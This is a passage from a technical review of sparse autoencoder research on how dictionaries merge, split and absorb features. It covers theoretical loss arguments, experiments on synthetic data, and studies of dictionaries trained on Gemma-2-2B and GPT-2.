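So TopK removes the incentive to merge only if *k* is high enough, and in practice it may often be too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that an SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, should have about 200–250 active latents per input. Most of the openly available SAEs they surveyed, across various models, have fewer than 100.

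All of these calculations concern which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not find that dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features like "bird" and "animal". For two such features, the ideal solution is known to merge them under some settings. None of the 200 SAEs merged any features, but none recovered the full set of true features either. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times as many active latents as active features, and most latents pointed well away from any true feature. Because their activations were so dense, these SAEs were far from the solutions Till compares, so the result is better evidence about the difficulty of training than about which dictionary the penalty favours. Merging does happen in other small experiments,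 including one in the replies to Till's post where the SAE did not learn any feature separately.

### An unlimited dictionary

One commenter on Till's post extended the argument to an infinitely large dictionary, which Gao and colleagues also describe. Given unlimited data, it could have a latent for every direction in which an activation vector can point. Each input would then need only one latent, and both L0 and L1 would be as low as possible. But the dictionary would be a list of all the inputs and would not show that a red square and a red circle are both red.

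Till replied that a single-layer encoder might not be able to do this. A latent has to fire for its own direction and not for neighbouring ones, but whether it fires depends only on a weighted sum of the input, which grows with the input's length. An input of length 2 that points 60° away from a latent's direction gives the same sum as an input of length 1 that points straight along it. Unless all inputs have the same length, many latents would fire at once.

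TopK avoids this difficulty. If *k* is 1, only the latent with the largest sum is active, and that is the latent whose direction is closest to the input's, whatever the input's length. Gao and colleagues add that an infinitely wide TopK autoencoder would be optimal before training. They start each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and with infinitely many random directions, one always fits the input.

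The limit requires an enormous number of latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider inputs of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-2, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257. A latent for every possible input would mean 50,257¹²⁸ latents, a number with 602 digits. They compare dictionaries by how many bits it takes to describe one activation vector. If *D* is the dictionary size and *B* is the number of bits for each activation, the description takes at most about

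$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

An existing GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active at a time, needs about 1,405 bits when *B* is 7. The one-latent dictionary needs about 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, almost all of them to identify which latent is active. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which is the product of 7 and 1,999 rather than the sum.) The one-latent dictionary therefore has a lower L0, 1 against 65, but the ordinary SAE has a shorter description length. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary SAE, because it captures only 93% of the variance while the one-latent dictionary is exact.

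### A wider dictionary or a weaker penalty

The simplest objection to Till's example is that the SAE is too small. With a fourth latent, it could represent both the merged pair and feature 3. Till accepts this if features 1 and 2 always occur in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the SAE may use the fourth latent for a second version of the pair, with more of feature 1 and less of feature 2, and a fifth for another version.

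Each new version of the merged latent lowers the loss less than the one before. Take inputs in which feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1. The first merged latent lowered L1 from 3 to 2.41, and one with exactly the right proportions lowers it to 2.24. At λ = 0.2, this lowers the loss by a further 0.034 or so per input, so these inputs have to be about 24 times as common as feature 3 before the second merged latent displaces it. This condition isn't very demanding for text, since a combination would have to be present in only about 3% of the text to displace a feature as rare as Arabic script was in Bricken and colleagues' training text.

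A dictionary could in principle be wide enough to include all the common combinations and all the rare features, but Till argues that the true features would then be hard to find among many combinations with only slightly different meanings. Till also suggests that this explains feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones.

Matching the number of latents to the number of features does not help either. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, and in Till's example the numbers already match. With too few latents, the reconstruction loss also pushes latents to mix features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) analyses an SAE with one latent and two features, where the second feature occurs only with the first. The loss is lowest when the latent points somewhere between the first feature and the sum of the two, because reconstructing both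 features imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing one perfectly.

The other objection is that λ is too high. A weaker penalty does protect rare features. In the three-latent example, the pair has to be 7.6 times as common as feature 3 when λ is 0.2, 16 times when λ is 0.1 and 170 times when λ is 0.01. But this only helps when the merged latent and the rare feature compete for the same place. If the dictionary has a latent to spare, merging changes the loss on each joint occurrence by

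$$-(2-\sqrt2)\,\lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

which is negative for any λ in the range where the SAE uses its latents at all. A smaller λ makes the advantage of merging smaller without reversing it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* likewise concludes that adjusting the penalty would probably not make an SAE prefer separate colours and shapes, since the pairs remain the sparser description.

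Till's own reply is that the penalty is needed. Without it, only reconstruction matters, and many sets of directions reconstruct the data equally well, including ones whose latents respond to unrelated things. Till doubts that any value of λ is both high enough to prevent this and low enough to prevent merging. The evidence is indirect. Bricken and colleagues tried a range of penalties and still found feature splitting everywhere, but this counts against an easy solution only if merging causes the splitting. Till proposes leaving λ unchanged and adding a second penalty on latents that point in similar directions.

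The commenter who described the unlimited dictionary was less worried about merging. They argued that an SAE that has to err should divide features too finely rather than lump unrelated ones together, because researchers can still trace how the pieces affect the network's output. Till answered that researchers would then have to work out how to separate the combinations, and that this would not help with the rare features the dictionary had left out.

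### Pairs that come from the network

Wattenberg and Viégas also expect dictionaries to contain many combinations, but because a network that binds features by multiplication may create *m*² pair directions. They cite the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied as a possible example. Its dictionary had no latent for English prepositions in general, but it had separate latents for prepositions in scientific or statistical writing and in discussions of poetry.

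Later work sometimes treats the two arguments as one. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write that sparsity leads an SAE to represent "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", and cite Wattenberg and Viégas for it, but that argument is Till's. The difference affects how to interpret the preposition latents. If the network binds "preposition" to "poetry" by multiplication, it has a direction for the pair and the dictionary has correctly found it. If the network adds the two, the dictionary has merged them so that one latent is active instead of two.

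Wattenberg and Viégas also suggest that with a systematic way to factor these combinations, researchers could recover the simpler features and use them to organise the dictionary. Factoring would be useful on Till's account too, but it could not recover a rare feature that never had a latent.

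## Experiments on synthetic data with known factors

Researchers can't compare a dictionary with a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. With synthetic data, they choose the feature directions, add them up to make activation vectors, and check whether an SAE recovers them. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest latent, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A latent that merges two perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

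### Two colours and two shapes

In March 2024, soon after Till's post, four researchers tested its argument on a small network. In effect, every input had one of two colours and one of two shapes. All four combinations were equally common, and each property had a strength between 0 and 1. The network learned to compress these inputs into two numbers and reconstruct them. It put the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis, for example red at (1, 0), blue at (−1, 0), square at (0, 1) and circle at (0, −1). Opposite directions work because no object is both red and blue. This is a factored code, and the vectors for the four colour-shape pairs lie between the axes.

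The researchers then trained SAEs on the network's two numbers with an L1 penalty, trying five learning rates and five penalty weights. When colour and shape always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned directions between the axes. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found even a single property.

The researchers were surprised that independent strengths made the pairs clearer. At almost every setting, the SAEs learned latents that pointed along the diagonals, halfway between a colour and a shape. Some SAEs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found single properties, but others trained with the same settings found pairs and reached a lower loss.

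In a third version, 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs then found the separate properties, but no learning rate or penalty weight made this reliable.

The researchers also tried two forms of Till's proposed penalty on latents that point in similar directions, and neither helped. This is probably because the four diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the four properties, so a penalty that depends only on those angles is equal for both dictionaries.

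### Were the pairs a mistake?

Several commenters thought the SAEs had not failed. One pointed out that an SAE receives only points in a plane, which axes at any angle can describe, and argued that nothing in the data marks the axes the researchers intended. Another argued that the diagonals were the data's principal directions, and that using them allows smaller activations. The post's lead author agreed that the true features of the equal-strength data were not the intended ones, and also came to doubt that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

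The concession seems right for equal strengths, where every vector lies on a diagonal. It is too strong for independent strengths, where the vectors fill a square evenly. Their variance is then the same in every direction, so the data have no principal directions in the usual statistical sense. The data still contain some information about the original axes, because the two coordinates are independent only along those axes.

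What favours the diagonals is the L1 penalty. Let *a* be the strength of the colour and *b* the strength of the shape, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Latents for the separate properties have an L1 of *a* + *b*, which averages 1. With four diagonal latents, the vector activates the nearest one at (*a* + *b*)/√2 and a neighbouring one at |*a* − *b*|/√2. These add up to √2 times the larger of the two strengths. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the average L1 is

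$$\sqrt2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.943$$

The pairs therefore lower L1 by about 6%, compared with 29% when the strengths are equal. L0 is 2 for both dictionaries. An ordinary encoder can produce these activations exactly, since each is the ReLU of a weighted sum.

In the version with single-property inputs, the same calculation instead favours a separate latent for each property. A colour alone at strength *a* has an L1 of *a* with separate latents, but √2 *a* with diagonal latents, because it lies midway between two diagonals. If 75% of inputs have one property, the average L1 is 0.625 for separate properties and 0.766 for pairs, assuming that the network keeps the same arrangement. Separate properties have the lower average L1 once about 22% of inputs have only one property. The SAEs that still learned pairs in this version had therefore probably converged to a solution with a higher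 loss than the factored one.

Till noticed a similar problem with the equal-strength data. The best possible latents for that data point exactly along the diagonals, but few of the SAEs learned latents close to these. Till suggested that training might get stuck because there are so few parameters to adjust in two dimensions.

A two-by-two grid has four properties and four pairs, so both dictionaries need the same number of latents. The experiment is therefore a weak test of Till's larger worry that combinations crowd out rare features. All four properties were equally common, and the four diagonal latents together could rebuild every input.

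### Too few active latents

Latents can also mix features when L0 is too low. The earlier proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that this mixing lowers reconstruction loss, and their experiments show which features mix.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One of them, the shared feature, tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents (L0) across a batch of inputs, so L0 can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. When training started from the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the shared feature, but nothing from one another. When the shared feature instead tended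 to be absent whenever the others were present, those latents came to include a negative amount of it.

The values of one factor exclude each other, so they are negatively correlated. If L0 is too low, the latent for red should therefore pick up negative components of blue and green, but not of "square", as long as colour and shape are independent. Low L0 would then distort the latents within each factor without creating colour-shape pairs.

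A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, especially those for common features. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would favor the wrong dictionary.

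The correct L0 for a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the overlap between latents and inputs as an indirect sign of it. A latent that represents one feature should have almost no overlap with most inputs, while a mixed latent should overlap with many. In the synthetic data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers limited to a few latents per concept also did best near 200, across more than 100 tasks. The agreement between these two results supports the idea that low-L0 dictionaries for language models contain mixed latents, although it can't show which features they mix.

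### Thousands of independent features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem than fitting 50 features into 100 dimensions, which doesn't require superposition. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each input. The feature directions were random, and the features occurred independently. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features in the data and the approximate number present in each input.

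They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes so that the smaller ones must also reconstruct the input.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, yet BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features were present in about 1 input in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

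Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The methods ranked in the same order on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic dataset with correlated features. At an L0 of 100, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other methods.

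Till predicted that latents could end up representing common combinations instead of rare features. Rare features did lack latents here, but this doesn't show that combinations were the reason, because the recovery score measures how close each true feature is to a latent and doesn't identify what the other latents represent. Chance alone would produce many common combinations. For example, two of the most common features occur together on about 0.4% of inputs, roughly nine times as often as the median feature occurs at all.

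On a real model, the usual quality scores might not reveal a failure like this. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B whose latents had to stay close to random starting directions. With BatchTopK, these restricted SAEs scored 0.88 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained SAEs. On a test that edits facts by changing latents, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Restricted TopK SAEs were also competitive with normal ones, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real models. This inference is weak, because they also argue that these scores can't be used to distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one.

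### Do latents persist when features combine?

If a network adds "yellow" to "shovel", the latents that are active for a shovel should stay active for a yellow shovel. A merged latent would instead replace the latents for the parts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether the latents for the parts stay active in synthetic data before turning to language models.

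Their main synthetic data had up to 100 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each present in 20% of inputs. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, then presented two features separately and then together. They compared the latents active for the combination with all those active for either feature alone. The overlap (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) was typically between 0.8 and 1. The main exceptions were narrow SAEs, which lost some of the expected latents but rarely activated unexpected ones. In a larger version, with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, results were poor for very narrow SAEs but good once the number of latents approached the number of features.

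This is evidence against pair latents replacing the latents for individual features, at least when features are independent and the dictionary is wide enough. It is weaker evidence that the latents match the true features, because an SAE with nearly all its latents active on every input would also score close to 1. The training inputs are also hardly sparse, since 5,000 features each present 20% of the time give about 1,000 features per input in 1,000 dimensions.

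The language models behaved differently. Bolik and colleagues compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions containing up to five added adjectives, and checked which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's original latents. Absorption may explain this, but the losses were broadly similar for Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce it.

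Many of the lost latents had been active at earlier layers, up to about 60% of them in the middle of the network. Most of these had fallen to around their activation threshold on the noun, and few were strongly negative. So the network itself may represent a noun differently after an adjective. In that case the activations would contain an interaction term, and the dictionary would not be the only cause of the lost latents.

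### Combinations missing from the training data

A factored dictionary should work on combinations that were absent from its training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this with between 50 and 10,000 features, usually ten active at a time, mixed at random into fewer dimensions. The first feature occurred only with features from one half of the list during training, and only with features from the other half at test time. This is like training on red squares and red circles, then testing on red triangles and red stars. The task was to tell whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5.

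An SAE's encoder finds the activations in one pass, with weights that depend on the training data. Sparse coding instead solves a separate problem for each input *y*, given a dictionary *W*:

$$\min_h \; \tfrac12\lVert y - Wh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Barin-Pacela and colleagues computed the activations with an algorithm called FISTA. It starts with all activations at zero, then adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them towards zero, repeating these two steps a hundred times or more. Which features occurred together in training can affect this procedure only through the dictionary.

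Exchanging parts let them test the dictionary and the encoder separately. The score in the table is the average correlation between each true feature's strength and the latent matched to it. The SAE rows exclude TopK because it behaved differently.

| Dictionary | How the activations are found | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| True directions (the "oracle") | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| Learned by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
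| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |

The oracle shows that the problem is solvable. It also classified about 97% of the held-out combinations correctly at every size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA barely helped, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main fault is in the learned dictionary. The SAE's latents had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, and correcting the lengths made no difference.

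The encoder was also at fault. In a small example, three features shared two dimensions, and features 1 and 3 never appeared together in training. An SAE with an extra encoder layer recovered the features almost perfectly on pairs it had seen in training. When features 1 and 3 appeared together, it encoded every input using combinations from its training data.

With 100 features, the TopK dictionary was much better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions. FISTA scored about 0.87 using this dictionary. In a separate experiment with 100 features, the score for the TopK SAE's own activations levelled off at around 0.35–0.45, so the encoder seems to have been weaker than the dictionary here.

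More data helped dictionary learning with FISTA far more than it helped the SAEs. With 100 features, its score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. It then classified 88% of held-out combinations correctly, compared with 68% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. The SAEs did worse than the linear classifier even with 100,000 samples.

Every learned dictionary failed when there were thousands of features. At 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity to the true directions was about 0.2–0.35 for dictionaries learned by either an SAE or FISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see large-scale dictionary learning as the main open problem, but a shortage of data may explain part of this result. These runs used 5,000 samples with ten active features each, so each feature appeared about ten times, compared with about 100 times in the successful run with 100 features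 and 1,000 samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 15 million samples to recover 50 features.

The SAEs' sparsity penalty was also very weak, at 0.0001 compared with 0.1 for FISTA. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents on each input, so their codes were not sparse. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried many penalties for FISTA on the SAE dictionaries and never came close to the oracle, so a poor choice of FISTA penalty doesn't explain the gap. But a stronger penalty during SAE training might have produced a better dictionary. Their results are good evidence that a new encoder can't fix these particular dictionaries, but weaker evidence that SAEs in general must learn bad ones.

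They also compared the methods on real activations, but without held-out combinations, because no public benchmark provides them. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for dictionary learning with FISTA, 94.6% for TopK SAEs and 95.6% for the raw activations.

### When latents merge and when they don't

The clearest pair latents appeared when every input had both a colour and a shape. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs separated 50 correlated features when L0 was set correctly, so correlation alone is not enough to cause mixing. When L0 was too low, correlated features mixed, but into blends rather than pair latents. When features were independent and the SAE was wide enough, the latents for single features usually stayed active when those features were combined.

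Plascencia found no merging of nested features in 200 SAEs, but these covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, so merging may occur in the others. The median cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.5–0.7, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery.

A low cosine similarity does not prove that a latent has merged several features. A latent that merges four perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of them, but many directions that match no combination in the data have similarities that low too. To identify a merger, researchers have to check that the latent's direction is close to a sum of features that occur together, and that the latent fires mainly when they do.

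The experiments also omit the most direct test of Till's argument, which would be to train SAEs on five colours and three shapes at every size from eight latents (one per property) to fifteen (one per pair), with some inputs that show only a colour or only a shape. This would show how many latents and how much co-occurrence it takes before SAEs learn pairs instead of properties.

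## Merged and split features in dictionaries trained on language models

As dictionaries trained on language models grow, their latents become more specific, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found this throughout their dictionaries. A dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to the word "the" in mathematical prose, while a dictionary with 16,384 latents had separate ones for "the" in narrower fields, such as machine learning. A still larger dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

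### Two explanations for splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the fine distinctions exist in the network itself. On this account, the network has many similar features packed closely together, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. A larger dictionary has enough latents to represent the members of the cluster separately.

Till suggests that the network might instead have one feature for the word "the" and others for topics such as mathematics and physics, and add them together. The latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics would then each merge a word with a topic, as the "red square" latent merges a colour with a shape. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, including rarer ones such as "the" in topology.

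Under both explanations, latents for "the" should point in similar directions. In Till's explanation, they share a word component. If the word and topic directions are perpendicular and equally strong, two latents with the same word and different topics have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the word component is twice as strong as the topic component, the similarity is 0.8. In Bricken and colleagues' explanation, every kind of "the" predicts a noun phrase, so each feature should have a similar effect on the neurons.

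The explanations differ over how the latents for one word relate to those for another. If the network adds words and topics, then moving from mathematics to physics should change the direction for "the" in the same way as the direction for "a":

$$d_{\text{the, maths}} - d_{\text{the, physics}} = d_{\text{a, maths}} - d_{\text{a, physics}}$$

SAEs usually scale every direction to length 1, which can break this equality, but the four directions would still fit into three dimensions. Separate fine features need not be related in this way. Till proposes a similar test of whether the direction for "the" in mathematics is roughly a combination of the directions for "the" and for mathematics. If this held consistently, Till would conclude that splitting comes from the SAE.

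Bricken and colleagues point out that the finer latents also make different next words more likely. The general mathematical latent raises the probability of "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem", while the machine-learning latent raises that of "dataset" and "classifier". This difference is consistent with fine features in the network, but the network could also produce it by adding a "the" direction to a direction for the subject. Their model has only one layer, so a latent's direct effect on the next-word scores is roughly a linear function of its direction. A "the" direction would raise the scores of nouns and a machine-learning direction would raise the scores of that field's vocabulary, so both would raise the scores of "dataset" and "classifier".

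How latents change with dictionary size fits an additive code fairly well. Small dictionaries often have latents for a word in any context, or for a context with any word, and larger ones replace them with latents for a particular word in a particular context. Bricken and colleagues found that latents merge as well as split as dictionaries grow, so the pattern is more complex than a branching tree. They also mention that a word and a context might together describe a whole family of these latents.

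On the other hand, they trained their dictionaries on the neurons of an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that applies a nonlinear function at each position. Such a layer is well suited to computing conjunctions, so it is not surprising that they found many there. Some of their examples also don't look like a word plus a topic. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, one favouring letters, one favouring digits, and one favouring strings that decode to ordinary text. The researchers had not expected the model to make that last distinction, which exists only within base64.

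### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary might also contain latents for things that a smaller one missed altogether. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these latents from refinements by moving latents from one SAE to another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

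If a latent from the larger SAE carries information that the smaller one lacks, adding it to the smaller SAE lowers the reconstruction error. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, adding the latent usually raises the error, because the reconstruction then includes the same content twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a guide. They classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, they set the threshold at 0.4.

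For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel. Adding them to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between the two SAEs.

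Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. These swaps usually lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents. Some groups were ordinary splits, but in others one latent from the larger SAE was similar to several in the smaller one, as a merged latent would be.

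The threshold is a rough guide to merging. A latent that merges two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. If it merges three, the similarity drops to 0.58, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE already had all three features.

Cosine similarity also doesn't measure when latents fire. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. In practice, similarity in direction and similarity in firing often agree. For the GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, Leask and colleagues found that one accounted for 87% of the variation in the other when cosine similarity was above 0.5.

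### A dictionary of dictionary directions

Leask and colleagues then tried to decompose latents by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. Each direction was one training example, and the meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct it from a few of its own 2,304 directions, called meta-latents.

One of the original latents responded to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt its direction from parts that the researchers could interpret:

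$$d_{\text{Einstein}} \approx a_1 m_{\text{science}} + a_2 m_{\text{famous people}} + a_3 m_{\text{Germany}} + \dots$$

The other parts were for astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, actions, and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

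On average, the meta-SAE used about four meta-latents per direction, so about 85 latents shared each meta-latent. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. To check the interpretations, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, then retraining the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary therefore look partly like sums of latents from a small one.

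Canonical units would be a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find them at any single size, because small dictionaries are incomplete and latents in large ones can often be divided. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

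The meta-SAE's reconstructions are good evidence that the latents' directions share parts, because combinations of four of its 2,304 directions could not rebuild unrelated directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions nearly as well. They are weaker evidence that the network builds "Einstein" by adding those parts, because the meta-SAE used only the decoder directions as data. Shi and colleagues note that the analysis tested neither activations nor interventions, so how the meta-SAE's parts relate to the model's own units is unresolved.

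The 45% of the variance left unexplained could include interaction terms, and even the explained part does not require a factored code. In the earlier example of fifteen perpendicular vectors, an additive approximation explained 43% of the variance although the code had no features for colour or shape. Directions can also share parts because, as Bricken and colleagues argued, features with similar effects tend to have similar directions. "Einstein" and "Heisenberg" could share a "Germany" component because both make German words more likely, even if the network recalls each physicist as a unit. The meta-SAE is itself a sparse dictionary, so its training also favours merging features that occur together.

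### When one property implies another

Two of the examples above include the first letter of a word, and spelling is a better test of whether the network uses such a part. The word "short" starts with S, so feature absorption can keep a "starts with S" latent from activating on it, as it kept the "animal" latent from activating on birds. A "red square" latent would affect a "red" latent in the same way, since every red square is red.

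*A is for Absorption* first shows the effect with four perpendicular features, the first present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When the second occurred only together with the first, still in 5% of inputs, the second feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions, and the first feature's latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

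The main experiment prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word. The researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the letter from the model's activations, then looked for latents that detected the same letters. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means it fired on every such word and no others. But it did not fire on "short", although both the probe and the model could identify that word's first letter.

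A different latent, which responded to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

To test whether this component mattered, the researchers set the "short" latent to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Shi and colleagues reported a drop of more than 6, compared with less than 0.5 for any other latent. When the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect.

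This is stronger evidence than the meta-SAE provides, because it shows that the model used one part of a latent for a specific task. On "short", the activation still contained a "starts with S" component that the model relied on, but that component was merged into another latent in the dictionary. However, this evidence comes from one latent in one SAE, and the probe only estimates the direction that the model uses.

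To measure absorption more widely, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but none of that letter's main latents fired on. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent affected the answer much more than the rest and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly. Rates were higher for wider and sparser SAEs.

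The researchers consider these rates underestimates, because the count excludes cases with several absorbing latents or a weakly active main latent. But they chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and Shi and colleagues point out that there is no estimate of false positives. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has already copied the letter to a later position.

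Some splitting in the same experiment was less troublesome. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", and anyone who found both could combine them to recover the general property. Absorption is harder to notice because the exceptions look arbitrary, and examples of the main latent firing don't show the cases where it fails to fire.

### Splitting a yes-or-no property

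Merging does not explain every case of splitting. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt for this task: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

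They built a dictionary from these attributes by averaging the activations for each value and subtracting the overall mean. This is the same additive approximation as before, with names and word order in place of colours and shapes. The dictionary reconstructed the activations well using one direction per attribute. To change an attribute, they subtracted the direction for its old value and added the direction for the new one. At least 80% of the time, the model then gave the same answer as it did with activations from a prompt in which the attribute had actually been changed.

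So a factored description with a single distinction for word order worked well. Yet SAEs trained on activations from this task divided word order, which has only two values, among ten or more latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, and the sets had no clear meaning. The split was partly reproducible across random seeds and training datasets, so Makelov and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains all of it.

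The effect also appeared in synthetic data that had no fine distinctions to find. The points formed two round clouds in 100 dimensions, and the intended dictionary had one latent for each cloud. A random dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower total loss across a wide range of sparsity penalties, probably because it could capture some of the scatter within each cloud, which two latents cannot represent. The comparison assumed unlimited data, so collecting more would not remove the effect.

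This shows that an SAE can split a feature when neither a second factor nor a finer feature exists, but it does not prove that the same thing happened in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the yes-or-no attribute may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's activations. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether the split latents affect the model differently.

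### Latents that fire together

How often latents fire together might also indicate whether they are combinations. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which trains SAEs with a penalty on latents that are easy to decompose, treats low co-occurrence as evidence that latents are harder to decompose. It measures co-occurrence with φ, the correlation between two on/off variables, which adjusts for how often each latent fires.

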